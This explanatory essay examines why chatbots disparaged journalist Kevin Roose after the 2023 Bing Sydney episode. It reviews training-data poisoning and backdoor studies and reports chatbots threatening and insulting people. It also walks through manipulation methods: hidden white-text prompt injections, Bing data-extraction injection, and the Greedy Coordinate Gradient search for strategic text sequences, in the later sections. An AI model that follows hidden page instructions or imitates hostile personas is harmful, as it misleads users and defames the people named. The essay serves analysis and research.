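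The criticism of "they saw me as a threat" is fair, but the rest of Roose's theory is also statistical, since it depends on scraped text and learned associations. Roose and Bjarnason both thought the hostility came from what people had written online. Roose attributed it to news stories about Sydney, and Bjarnason to ordinary dislike of Roose.

Bjarnason's claim about the most common response is too strong. A request for Roose's biography will mostly bring up his jobs and books, no matter how many people dislike him. The claim works better for the Llama 3 user's question, because "How do you feel about" a person is a request for an opinion. The opinions that people post about a well-known columnist probably lean negative, though Bjarnason did not count or sample any. His explanation also leaves out post-training, which usually suppresses such insults.

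There is certainly some dislike of Roose for a model to learn from. Defector's June 2025 essay *Toward a Theory of Kevin Roose* speculates at length and without sympathy about what could lead a journalist to behave as he does. In *media training (ft. kevin roose)*, a friendly 2025 interview, Jasmine Sun joked that he gets yelled at on the social network Bluesky all day, and he replied that he was now invincible. Both are too recent to have influenced Llama 3, but people had surely criticized him in public before then.

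Some of that criticism was about Sydney. Roose told Sun that people had accused him of seeking a sensational story about a misbehaving chatbot. He denied it, saying that he had sent the transcript to his editors late at night because he thought they would enjoy it, and that they had decided to publish it. A model trained on complaints about the Sydney column would have learned hostility both from people, as Bjarnason thought, and from the column's aftermath, as Roose thought.

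None of the accounts quotes more than the last sentence of the Llama 3 reply. The missing paragraphs would help decide between Roose's theory and Bjarnason's. Complaints about Sydney's treatment would favor Roose's theory, or at least suggest that the model was writing as Sydney, while complaints about Roose's journalism in general would favor Bjarnason's.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

No systematic test of how 2025 or 2026 models describe Roose appears to have been published. Gwern's *'Bing Sydney AI' directory* lists several dozen articles, papers and posts about Sydney, some from 2026, and none of their titles suggests such a test. It is therefore unknown whether current models are still hostile toward him. Without a measurement from 2024, a new test could not show whether the hostility had declined.

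The most direct statement on the question is a LessWrong comment guessing that Bing Chat's anger had spread to other models through their training data and that developers had probably removed it by the time of the 2026 models. The commenter was not confident of this and gave no examples from any later model. The comment is also weak evidence about remarks on Roose because the anger it describes was directed at security researchers. It mentions the Times journalist only as someone the chatbot had tried to separate from his wife.

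In 2024, Gwern predicted that the leading private models would keep a latent ability to write as Sydney unless developers deliberately filtered it out, but that this ability would be hard to bring out in normal use. Anyone who succeeded would need so much prompting that critics would blame the prompt. Gwern also expected Sydney to be stronger in Llama 4, which would train on images, because much of the original Bing Chat text survives only in screenshots. The forecast came without test results. It concerns the persona in general, so the persona could survive without any particular hostility toward Roose. But if the forecast is right, ordinary users could stop seeing insults while a determined user could still produce them, so a lack of new screenshots would not show that the hostility had gone.

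Roose's own recent remarks do not settle whether chatbots are still hostile to him either. In the interview with Sun he said that the Sydney story "will haunt me until the day I die", but he was talking about how a column he wrote in only 45 minutes got more attention than anything else he had done. He also said that an AI model was now his first stop for learning an unfamiliar subject. That suggests any remaining hostility was not getting in the way of his work, although a chatbot would have no reason to mention him when answering a technical question. He said he was saving the juicier details of the Sydney evening for his book.

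The book, *The AGI Chronicles*, is a history of the race to build artificial general intelligence and is due out on 6 October 2026. In CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, an interview about the book, he called current models "very intelligent, charming sociopaths". He was worried that they were becoming good at deception and at covering their tracks. The published interview, which CBS News edited for length, does not cover how chatbots describe him. Asked whether researchers now understood why models act as they do, Roose said that there had been a little progress but that "we're still much more in the dark than not". In 2024 he had been more willing to explain why chatbots disparaged him.

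## Did the coverage cause the hostility?

Roose attributed the hostile remarks to AI companies training their models on stories about Sydney. At least four other explanations are possible. Models may repeat what human critics have written about him, or write as Sydney when a question prompts them to. They may find the coverage through search, as Bing Chat did in February 2023. Or chatbots may occasionally insult any well-known reporter, and readers sent Roose the insults about him.

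Most of these explanations involve the coverage, but in different ways. If Roose was right, the stories made disparaging text about him more likely in almost any context. If models were writing as Sydney, the stories only supplied a character with a history, and the user's question prompted the model to play it. A model can also read the stories through a search engine without having trained on them. If models were repeating human criticism, the coverage explains only the complaints about his Sydney column, and people have criticized him for plenty of other things. So the coverage could have caused the hostility even if no model learned to treat Roose as a threat.

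### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different answers, so anyone with access to several models could test them. In the table, the "opinion question" is the Llama 3 user's question, "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" Search is off unless noted.

| Explanation | Request for Roose's biography | Opinion question about Roose | Opinion question, model trained before February 2023 | Opinion question about a comparable columnist |
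|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grudge learned from Sydney coverage | Hostile | Hostile | Neutral | Neutral |
| Repeated human criticism | Mostly neutral | Hostile | Hostile, if critics were already writing | Hostile, if people dislike the columnist as much |
| Writing as Sydney | Neutral | Often hostile, in Sydney's voice | Neutral | Mostly neutral |
| Coverage found through search | Neutral | Neutral; hostile with search on | Neutral; hostile with search on | Depends on the pages found |
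| Selective sharing | Rarely hostile | Rarely hostile | Rarely hostile | Rarely hostile |

The learned grudge and Sydney role explanations both predict that models became hostile only after February 2023, so comparing old and new models cannot distinguish them. Asking for a biography of Roose can, because a model does not need to play a character to write one. If training had made a model hostile to Roose in general, the hostility should show in the adjectives it picks and the episodes it emphasizes, whereas the Sydney role should not affect the biography. Replacing Roose's name with another columnist's would also help, since hostility that comes from the role should carry over to the new target.

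The sports and culture site Defector has published some of the harshest human criticism of Roose, but it faults him for being too generous to chatbots, the opposite of Sydney's supposed complaint. *If Kevin Roose Was ChatGPT With A Spray-On Beard, Could Anyone Tell?*, from the spring of 2024, attacks him for crediting a chatbot with playful intelligence and emotional intuition. *Only Kevin Roose’s Editors Despise Him More Than I Do* objects to a sentence in which he called AI systems intelligent while discussing whether they might be conscious. A model that had absorbed this kind of criticism would call him gullible and would hardly accuse him of destroying a fellow machine. Both articles came out too late to affect Llama 3.1, whose training text ended in 2023, but they show what a model repeating Roose's human critics would be likely to write.

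These explanations can also apply together. A chatbot could find a page about Sydney through search and then play Sydney because the question encouraged it, and someone could share that response because it was the strangest of ten.

### What the screenshots can show

In the passage that Longreads reprinted, Roose wrote that readers sent him screenshots "for months after the Sydney story". The dates of those screenshots matter more than his account suggests, because developers still have to train and test a model after its training text ends. *Llama Llama 3 405B*, a review of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, gives the end of 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, and Meta released the model the following July. At that pace, a model trained on the Sydney coverage would have reached the public around September 2023 at the earliest. Companies can add newer text in post-training, so the limit is not strict.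 But any hostile answers from the spring of 2023 probably came from search or from the wording of the question, because the scraping that Roose described would not have had time to affect the models.

Roose's theory fits the Llama 3 reply of 2024 better than the early screenshots, because by then the coverage had had time to enter training text. In his column, Roose attributes both to the same cause, but they probably had different causes.

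We also can't tell from the screenshots whether the tendency was strong or weak. If a thousand readers each asked about Roose once, at least one would almost certainly get an insult to share, whether the chatbot insulted him in half its answers or in only 2% of them. Dividing the number of screenshots by the number of questions would help, but nobody knows either figure.

Readers had little reason to send Roose chatbots' insults about anyone else. Even if chatbots were just as rude about other technology columnists, he would have received the same messages. Either selective sharing or a real tendency could therefore explain his impression that chatbots were hostile whenever his name came up.

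### Sydney in later models

The Sydney role can explain the hostility only if later models can write as Sydney. The Llama 3.1 samples that Gwern described suggest that at least one can, and that users could bring the character out by name. Gwern thought Sydney-like behavior in Claude 3 Opus and in Microsoft's Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat, might also descend from the Bing conversations, given when those models appeared. Timing is weak evidence, because every model of that period trained on a lot of text about all kinds of threatening AI. Copilot differs from the other models because Microsoft had access to its own records of the Sydney conversations as well as to the public web.

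Gwern also noted that the persona might fade because OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly training on more and more synthetic text, which other models generate for training, and this could crowd out text scraped from the web. Developers might also discard the Twitter screenshots of Sydney's replies as low quality. If so, a model could have read many news stories about Sydney but fairly little of what the chatbot wrote.

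A model can turn hostile without knowing anything about the person it is talking to. In early 2024, some users addressed Copilot as "SupremacyAGI". Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* recounts that it threatened one user with torture and death and told them to kneel and beg for mercy. Microsoft called the prompt an exploit and patched it within days. These users had no earlier quarrels with chatbots for the press to report. The name in the question was enough to make Copilot play a tyrannical machine like those in its training text. The Llama 3 user's question may have worked in a similar way, by implying a past with Roose that only Sydney had.

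The largest collection of text by the later Sydney comes from the Czech linguists Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*. They asked 12 models for a long fairy tale about two animals that would be a hidden metaphor for some topic, such as the coexistence of humans and AI, the ideal relationship between two AIs, or the model's own situation. Each model wrote under three conditions:

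- with no system prompt, which gives the model's default persona;
- with the original Bing Chat instructions from early 2023, a condition the researchers call Classic Sydney;
- with a system prompt of three words, "You are Sydney", which they call Memetic Sydney.

Twelve models, three personas, six topics and the 21 possible pairs of seven animals give 4,536 texts. The paper lists only 11 models, and it gives two conflicting version numbers for one of them, a Google Gemini model, so it is worth checking the labels before reusing the corpus.

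The three-word prompt contains no description of Sydney, so any resemblance to the 2023 chatbot must come from the model's weights. Milička and Bednářová found a resemblance in a fable by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from 2025. The fable repeats nearly identical short sentences, as the original Sydney did. They think a badly chosen sampling method caused this habit in 2023. Newer models do not have that fault, so they seem to have learned the habit from the texts.

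The paper gives this as an example, without a count, and parallel sentences are common in children's stories. A proper test would check whether the repetition is more frequent under "You are Sydney" than with no system prompt, and whether that difference is missing in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the two models tested that date from the period of the original Sydney. "You are Sydney" should suggest a woman's name or an Australian city to a model trained before February 2023. The researchers have published all the texts, so anyone could run this comparison.

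The original Bing instructions, which helped produce Sydney in one model in 2023, mostly produced caution in later models. Under those instructions, Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of its 126 requests, GPT-4o refused 25, and models generally wrote shorter stories. Claude 4.5 Sonnet pointed out that it was Claude, then wrote the fables anyway. The name "Sydney" alone was enough for at least one of the later models to imitate Sydney's style.

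This evidence does not show whether the Sydney character is hostile to Roose. The prompts ask for a story about, say, a turtle and a hedgehog, and none mentions a journalist, an article or anything that happened in 2023. The researchers did not measure hostility toward anyone. A model could learn Sydney's sentence rhythms from the transcripts without learning any hostility toward the people in them. The corpus supports one part of the argument, that newer models can write in a recognizably Sydney-like way when someone supplies the name. Testing whether that character is hostile to Roose would take a different prompt.

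### Names, news and jokes

For models to learn hostility toward a journalist from coverage, they have to associate the tone of news about a person with that person's name. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, showed that the language models of 2018 and 2019 did this. They had each model write 50 continuations of "[name] is a", each 150 tokens long, for each of the most common American given names and the given names of people often in the news. A separate program then scored how negative each continuation was, from 0 to 1.

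In GPT2-XL, the largest of OpenAI's GPT-2 models, the continuations for "Donald" had an average negativity score of 0.546, against 0.331 for all names. "Hillary" scored 0.490. The standard deviation across names was 0.077, so "Donald" was almost three standard deviations above the average. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web text that included a lot of news. In a model trained mainly on Wikipedia, neither name was among the ten most negative. The models also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training text, but the result is consistent with news coverage making the continuations more negative.

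The researchers studied given names, and the effect should be stronger for a full name that few people share. When they typed only "Robert", GPT2-XL hardly ever continued with "Mueller" because there are too many other Roberts, although news outlets had mentioned Robert Mueller more than 320,000 times. Far fewer people are named Kevin Roose. On the other hand, the politicians in the study had between 50,000 and nearly three million mentions in the news, and most of the attention to Roose came from one story.

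The results also show why a study of Roose needs other names for comparison. More than three years before Sydney, "Kevin" was among the ten most negative names in two of the eight models, and in the medium-sized GPT-2 it scored 0.546 against an average of 0.350. This may have come from some other Kevin or from chance, since the name does not stand out in the other GPT-2 models. "Alice" was the most negative name of all in GPT2-XL, for no obvious reason. A researcher who tested only Roose's name and found a current model slightly negative about him might attribute to the New York Times column something that was already there in 2019.

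Negative text near a person's name is also different from hostility toward that person. Court reporters' names appear beside crimes, and at least one chatbot falsely described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as the criminal in cases he had covered. That association was enough to produce the error without any hostility toward him.

Training data includes jokes as well as news. In 2024 the technology writer Ashlee Vance posted a message telling AIs to distrust Roose. People who know the Sydney story can tell that he was joking, but the software that collects training text stores the post the same way as a serious warning, and a chatbot with search could find and repeat it. One post among trillions of tokens will probably have no effect on its own, but many people have joked about chatbots resenting Roose, and each joke makes text that links his name to AI hostility slightly more common.

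Roose's August 2024 column put the sentence "I hate Kevin Roose", attributed to a chatbot, in front of a large readership, and other sites copied it. Any model whose training text extends past that month may have been trained on the claim that chatbots hate Roose, along with his theory of why. A 2026 model that disparaged him could be repeating that story, so a researcher would have trouble telling whether the original coverage had any effect. A fair test of the Sydney coverage's effect therefore needs a model whose training text ends between February 2023 and August 2024.

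### Experiments that plant text in training data

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Roose in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024) that if a model memorizes a piece of online text, the text is "memorialized in the language model". Researchers have studied how much text this takes mostly as a security problem, by deliberately poisoning training data and measuring what the resulting model does.

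*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment that most resembles a change in reputation. The researchers trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, and their own planted documents made up 0.1% of that text. In what they call a belief-manipulation attack, the documents were short conversations in which a user asks for a comparison and the assistant always favors the same side. Half of the 100 comparisons were between products, such as HP and Epson printers. The other half had a correct answer, and the researchers planted the wrong one. They wrote 50 questions for each comparison, used 40 in training and kept 10 to test whether the bias carried over to new wording.

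The poisoned models consistently gave the planted side a higher probability than unpoisoned models did, for both products and facts. The effect survived post-training, after which the 7-billion-parameter model told a user that Texas is slightly smaller than California and made up areas for both states to match. Unlike most poisoning attacks, this one needs no secret phrase to trigger it, so it would affect anyone who asked about the subject. That makes it a reasonable way to model how a person's reputation might shift.

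But the planted text made up a far larger share of the training data than news coverage could. If the planted conversations filled the whole 0.1%, each of the 4,000 training questions took up about 25,000 tokens, so the model must have seen each short exchange hundreds of times. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 15 billion. Roose's transcript is roughly 13,000 tokens long, so reaching that share would take more than a million copies. Zhang and colleagues also tried smaller shares, and one attack still worked at 0.001%, but it only made the model produce gibberish. They did not test how little text would change a belief.

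The planted text was also written as chat, with the assistant stating the opinion directly, whereas a news story describes events in the third person. The Sydney coverage is a partial exception because it includes Roose's transcript of a conversation between a chatbot and a user called Kevin. The transcript should have influenced models more than ordinary news. But a model that imitated it directly would be affectionate, so any hatred would have to come from the commentary or from the model's own continuation of the story.

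Zhang and colleagues also planted conversations in which the assistant complied with harmful requests, and this attack did not measurably outlast post-training. That result counts against the idea that hostile rants would survive in an ordinary assistant. Developers train assistants specifically to avoid unsafe responses, but nothing in standard post-training corrects a preference for HP printers. Several paragraphs of hatred for a named person look more like an unsafe response than a product preference. If coverage did change models' descriptions of Roose, the lasting effect in a finished assistant would probably be a slightly colder biography, which readers would be unlikely to notice or screenshot.

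*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) at first seems to make Roose's theory much more plausible. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text. Each document started with ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, so that the model would write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce gibberish.

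The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens in total, roughly as many as 30 copies of Roose's transcript, and made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The web certainly holds more than 250 documents about Roose and Sydney, so the coverage easily passes the threshold if the number of documents matters rather than their share of the training data.

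The comparison fails because the trigger was a phrase that presumably appeared nowhere else in the training text, and every planted document followed it with the same kind of output. The model had one simple rule to learn and no evidence against it. Roose's name appeared in a lot of text before February 2023, and most documents that mention him follow his name with his job, not with abuse. Training on 250 consistent documents of that sort would teach a model that Kevin Roose is a New York Times columnist who had a strange conversation with a chatbot. Souly and colleagues also noted that more complex behaviors may need more data, and they did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. When they kept training on clean text, a related backdoor that switched the model from English to German gradually weakened.

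Souly and colleagues cite a more relevant experiment from 2023, in which Wan and colleagues showed that about 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat an arbitrary phrase as negative. That is almost exactly the effect Roose suspected. But Wan and colleagues planted the examples in the instruction data used for post-training. Companies assemble and check this data themselves, and it does not normally include news articles posted on the web.

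It is also unclear how new text competes with what a model has already learned about someone. *Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of models that developers update with further pretraining, noted that nobody knew whether repeated, plausible misinformation could overwrite facts a model already had. Its background section compares the possible effect to illusory truth, people's tendency to believe a statement more after hearing it often. Roose had been publishing for years by 2023, so the Sydney stories had to compete with an established description of him. A reporter who was unknown before a scandal would be much more exposed to the effects of new coverage.

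None of these experiments involved text about AI, but *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stories about badly behaved AI make models behave badly. The researchers trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on the same base of 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by a shorter stage on better text. They left the text unchanged for the first model. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, along with unfavorable mentions of fictional machines such as HAL 9000. For the other two, they added about 1% synthetic documents, including invented news articles and film plots, in which AI systems behaved badly (the third model) or well (the fourth). They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions.

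| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios that the added documents covered | Misaligned choices, scenarios they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing AI discussion clearly reduced bad choices, which suggests that ordinary writing on the web, Sydney stories included, makes a model more likely to choose badly when it plays an AI. But the filter flagged more than 9% of the pretraining text, so it removed much besides stories about misbehavior. Adding bad stories had a much smaller effect, only 6 points, and no effect on scenarios the stories did not cover. After post-training, the model with the added bad stories chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model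 that has seen a lot of bad behavior may be easier to train to behave well. However, some versions that received the bad stories only late in training still showed an increase after post-training. Most conditions had only one training run, so small differences might be partly due to chance.

This experiment is the best available evidence that reading about AI changes how a model behaves as an AI. If the result applies to Sydney, the coverage could have made later chatbots a little more likely to act like menacing machines. But the effect would have applied to all users, not just journalists, because nothing in the experiment concerned a particular person. The experiment supports the idea that chatbots were playing the Sydney role more than the idea that they held a grudge, since the models' behavior changed in the role they were told to play.

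Something similar happens in post-training. Schneier's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* reprints the abstract of a study in which researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century, and cited the telegraph as a major recent invention. If a model has learned about a chatbot that was in love with Roose and was restricted after he wrote about it, it could similarly fill in the rest of that character.

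The most likely explanation for Llama 3's reply is therefore that the model learned a character from the coverage and the question prompted it to answer as that character. This could be true even if the coverage did not lower Roose's standing in general, and there is no good evidence that it did. But the explanation rests on a single reply, most of which is unpublished.

### A before-and-after test

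A researcher could check most of this with existing models. Meta published Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 as both base models and assistants. Meta says Llama 2's pretraining text ends in September 2022, five months before Sydney, and Llama 3.1's ends after the main coverage but before Roose's 2024 column. Comparing the base models is safer, because Meta post-trained Llama 2's assistant on newer text, some from as late as July 2023.

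A simple comparison would still mislead. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion, according to *Llama Llama 3 405B*, so the newer model has learned more about every columnist, including more complaints. If it is ruder about Roose, it may be ruder about all of them. The standard remedy in economics is a difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest:

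Effect = (Roose after − Roose before) − (others after − others before)

Here "Roose after" is the share of the newer model's answers about Roose that are disparaging, and "others" are similar columnists who had nothing to do with Sydney. They should write about technology for large publications, and at least one should be named Kevin. Before 2023, the web should have had about as much text about them as about Roose, with a similar amount of criticism.

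Suppose the researcher chooses five such columnists. For each columnist, the researcher asks each model for a short biography 200 times and asks the opinion question 200 times, without search. A base model only continues text, so the researcher presents every question in the same interview format. A rater who does not know which model wrote an answer marks it as disparaging or not. The figures in the next table are invented.

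| Question | Subject | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | Roose | 3% | 15% | +12 points |
| Biography | Five other columnists | 4% | 9% | +5 points |
| Opinion | Roose | 8% | 46% | +38 points |
| Opinion | Five other columnists | 10% | 18% | +8 points |

The estimate is 12 − 5 = 7 points for biographies and 38 − 8 = 30 points for opinions. Without the comparison group, the researcher would have reported 12 and 38.

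With this many answers, random variation in the models' output makes the biography estimate uncertain by about 6 points either way, so it could be anywhere from 1 to 13. That range seems to rule out zero, but it doesn't account for differences between columnists that are unrelated to sampling. If the five individual changes were −1, 2, 5, 8 and 11 points, Roose's 12 would be the largest of the six by only 1 point, and he would have a one-in-six chance of ranking first even if Sydney had no effect. To reduce that chance to one in 20, the researcher would need 19 comparison columnists. Asking more questions about the same five would not reduce it.

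The estimate also assumes that without the Sydney coverage, Roose's figures would have changed as much as the other columnists' did, which nobody can check directly. He has become better known since 2023, and more fame brings more criticism of every kind. Comparing him with columnists who also became more prominent in 2023 would reduce the problem.

The 30-point effect on the opinion question is much larger, and the researcher would want to know what caused it. Answers in which the model claims to be Sydney, or mentions the restrictions on Bing Chat, would point to the role. The researcher could also invent a columnist, state in the prompt that her article led a company to restrict its chatbot, and ask the newer model the opinion question about her. If 40% of the answers were disparaging, against 46% for Roose, the 6-point difference would be well within the noise, and the model would be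 responding to what the person had done to a chatbot. If only 5% were, the hostility would depend on Roose's name. The researcher should also ask the older model about the invented columnist. If it were as hostile to her as the newer model, decades of science fiction would have been enough to make a model hostile to a reporter on a chatbot's behalf, without the Sydney coverage.

This design cannot separate a grudge from human complaints about the Sydney column itself, since both entered the training text at the same time. A controlled experiment could separate them by continuing the pretraining of three copies of the Llama 2 base model, one on factual news reports about Sydney, one on posts criticizing Roose for the column, and one on the same amount of unrelated news from February 2023. Tice and colleagues used a similar method, adding a billion tokens at the end of training, half of them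 synthetic documents, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. They found that text added that late changed their base models more than text spread throughout training. So if the copy trained on news reports still described Roose neutrally, that would be strong evidence against Roose's theory. If it turned hostile, that would show only that such reports can cause hostility when a model is trained on them last and in bulk.

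## Roose's attempt to change what chatbots said, August 2024

In his column of 30 August 2024, Roose reported chatbots' hostile remarks about him and described his attempt to get better answers out of them. He did not test why they disparaged him. A startup measured his standing with chatbots, and several AI researchers gave him advice. He then hid text on his personal website and tried a string of tokens that a computer search had found. *The Telegram Problem + Gov. Kathy Hochul on School Phone Bans* (2024), an episode of The New York Times podcast Hard Fork released the same day, covered his use of "secret codes" on chatbots.

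### Profound's measurement

Roose first went to Profound, a startup that tracks how AI systems describe brands. Its chief executive told the website host Wix that Profound had launched in August 2024, so it was new when the column appeared. Bjarnason inferred from the column that Profound sends chatbots many questions through their developer interfaces and uses other software to score how favorable the answers are. It could then work out which keywords and questions raise or lower the score. On its website, Profound recommends that brands track how often AI answers mention them, how favorable the mentions are, whether the answers cite their pages, and how they compare with competitors.

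This is a better way to measure a reputation than collecting readers' screenshots, because it also counts neutral and favorable answers. But no report of the column gives Profound's figures for Roose, the questions it asked or the chatbots it queried. The reports also don't mention a second round of measurement after he made his changes, which would be needed to show an improvement.

According to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*, AI experts told Roose to place favorable information about himself on websites that chatbots often use as sources. A chatbot with search reads only a few pages before it answers, so one paragraph on one of those pages affects the answer more than many pages it doesn't open.

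Bjarnason thought this could not work for individuals, because it takes enormous volumes of authoritative writing to get into training data or to rank highly in search results. He is probably right about training data, and about searches that many companies compete for, such as "best laptop". But a search for one person's name has few competing results, and a personal website often ranks near the top, so Roose already controlled one of the pages that a chatbot was most likely to read about him.

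### Riedl's hidden note

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told The New York Times that chatbots are "highly suggestible". He had tested this a year earlier by adding a note to his website in white letters on a white background, according to a 2024 article that the blogger grishka quoted. In the note, Riedl greeted Bing and told it that mentioning his expertise in time travel was very important. Bing soon described him as a time travel expert.

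A web page's file contains both the words and the instructions for displaying them, including their color. A browser follows the instructions, so a visitor sees a blank space where Riedl put his note. The software that prepares pages for a chatbot often passes on only the words, so the note reached the model as ordinary text.

The note contained a false fact and an order to repeat it. The order was a prompt injection that came from a web page instead of the user. On 1 March 2023, Willison (2023) had drawn attention to a more dangerous version. Researchers had shown that if a user let Bing Chat see the websites open in the browser, text on one of them could make the chatbot try to extract the user's personal information, with no visible sign of the change.

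Bing must have found Riedl's note through search, although the blogger called the trick a hack of the model's training data. According to Bing's hidden instructions, the model's knowledge ended in 2021. By the time of the 2024 article, Bing had stopped calling Riedl a time travel expert. Someone who saw only its answers could not tell whether Microsoft had begun to filter out hidden text, Riedl had edited his page, or Bing had started to rank other pages above his.

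### White text and the moon orphanages

Roose used the same method, adding white text and coded instructions to his personal website that told AI models to portray him favorably, as The Decoder reported. No report of the column names who suggested the method to him, though Riedl seems the most likely person. Within days, chatbots praised him and left out the earlier negative coverage unless he asked about it. Roose wrote that he could not be certain whether this was a coincidence or the result of his efforts, but that "the differences felt significant".

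Roose also wrote in the hidden text that he had received the Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon, a detail so odd that a chatbot could have got it only from his page. ChatGPT included the prize in its answer but labeled it humorous and untrue.

ChatGPT must have read the hidden text, because nobody else had written about Roose's moon orphanages. This is the firmest result of the trial. The hidden text may not have caused the praise, though, since a model can read one page and base its answer on others. The reports describe only ChatGPT's response to the moon-orphanage claim. A chatbot that did not mention it might never have fetched the page, or might have read the claim and left it out as nonsense.

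ChatGPT's label was evidently a judgment about the claim's content, since there are obviously no orphanages on the moon, and it doesn't show that the software had detected white letters. The Decoder suggested that a less obviously false statement might have fooled the model. Riedl's experience gives this some support, because Bing repeated a claim that was nearly as silly. A dull invention, such as second place in a county spelling contest, would have been a better test of whether ChatGPT would accept a planted claim. But the moon orphanages were a sensible choice for a journalist, since no reader would mistake them for fact if a chatbot repeated the claim.

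### How a strategic text sequence works

White text is ordinary language that people cannot see. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) found that meaningless text can also change a model's answer. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, they studied whether a seller could get a chatbot to recommend a product by adding what they called a strategic text sequence to the product's page.

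Kumar and Lakkaraju invented ten coffee machines and wrote an entry for each, with details such as name, description, price, capacity and customer rating. They gave the entries to Llama-2, an open model from Meta. They used the system prompt to request a numbered list of recommendations, and the user's message was a request for an affordable coffee machine. They assumed that the search step had already fetched the target product's entry, because a seller cannot influence a model that never reads the entry.

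Their first target was the ColdBrew Master, which cost $199 and which Llama-2 almost never recommended. They wanted the answer to begin with "1. ColdBrew Master". For any sequence s, they could measure how far the model was from doing this:

Loss(s) = −ln P("1. ColdBrew Master" | prompt containing s)

Here P is the probability that the model opens its answer with those words. The loss is 6.9 when P is 0.001 and 0.7 when P is 0.5, so a better sequence has a lower loss. Controlling the opening is enough because the model then continues in a way that fits what it has already written.

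Nobody could find the best sequence by trying them all. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁵ different sequences of only ten tokens. Kumar and Lakkaraju used an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which other researchers had developed to get harmful answers out of models with safety training. It works as follows:

1. The software fills the sequence with dummy tokens, all asterisks, and inserts it into the target product's entry.
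2. It runs the model and calculates the loss.
3. It calculates the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the loss would fall if a different token stood at each position in the sequence.
4. It picks a position at random and replaces the token there with one of the most promising candidates.
5. It returns to step 2. Kumar and Lakkaraju ran 2,000 rounds for each product.

The gradient is only an estimate, because a token cannot change by a small amount the way a number can. So the original algorithm tries many replacements in each round and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

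The sequences look like gibberish. One, which includes the words "expect formatted XVI RETedly", came after "Cold brew lovers" in the field describing the ColdBrew Master's ideal buyer. Llama-2's answer reproduced only the readable part of that field, so a customer would not have noticed anything strange. The answer called the ColdBrew Master relatively inexpensive and listed it first, ahead of a $59 machine. It left out a $29 French press.

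A real search tool would not always list products in the same order, so Kumar and Lakkaraju also tested their sequences on shuffled lists. They ran the model 200 times with the sequence and 200 times without it, using a new random order for each pair of runs, and compared the product's rank in the two answers. They ranked products by where each first appeared in the answer, with a missing product below all ten. They then searched for a sequence again, shuffling the list in every round to favor tokens that worked in many orders. They did the same for a second target, the QuickBrew Express.

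| | ColdBrew Master ($199) | QuickBrew Express ($89) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rank without a sequence | Almost never listed | Second |
| Rounds needed to reach first place, fixed order | 100 | 1,000 |
| Sequence found with a fixed order, tested on shuffled lists | Rank improved in about 40% of trials, stayed the same in about 60%, and fell in a tiny fraction | Rank fell about as often as it improved |
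| Sequence found with shuffled lists, tested on shuffled lists | Rank improved much more often and almost never fell | Rank improved more often and seldom fell |

The QuickBrew Express result matters more to sellers, because few customers who want something affordable will buy a $199 machine, whatever the chatbot recommends. The sequence the researchers found with a fixed order did not help the QuickBrew Express once they shuffled the list. Shuffling the list during the search made the method practical.

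Kumar and Lakkaraju tested one model with one request and one catalog. Llama-2 may also have been easy to manipulate. In the answer they printed, it ranked a $349 machine third for a user who had asked for an affordable one, so price had little effect on its recommendations.

The method requires a model's weights, because the software uses them to calculate gradients. A seller cannot get the weights of ChatGPT or Gemini, and would have to find a sequence on an open model and hope that it also worked on the private one. Kumar and Lakkaraju noted that sequences the same algorithm had developed on other models also worked on GPT-4, but the evidence they cited came from attacks on safety training. They did not test whether sequences that raised a product's rank on one model would also do so on another.

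Bjarnason predicted that companies like Profound could easily use their existing tools to find such sequences. But a tool that submits questions and scores the answers can't access the gradients that guide the search, so it would need a different and probably slower method.

### The sequence that praised Roose

According to Bjarnason, Roose consulted Kumar and Lakkaraju and got a text sequence for himself. Harrison Dupré reported that researchers entered it into a chatbot like any other prompt. Bhargava wrote in *How To Get Hated by AI* that the sequence "completely transformed" the answer to the question that had led Llama 3 to say it hated Roose.

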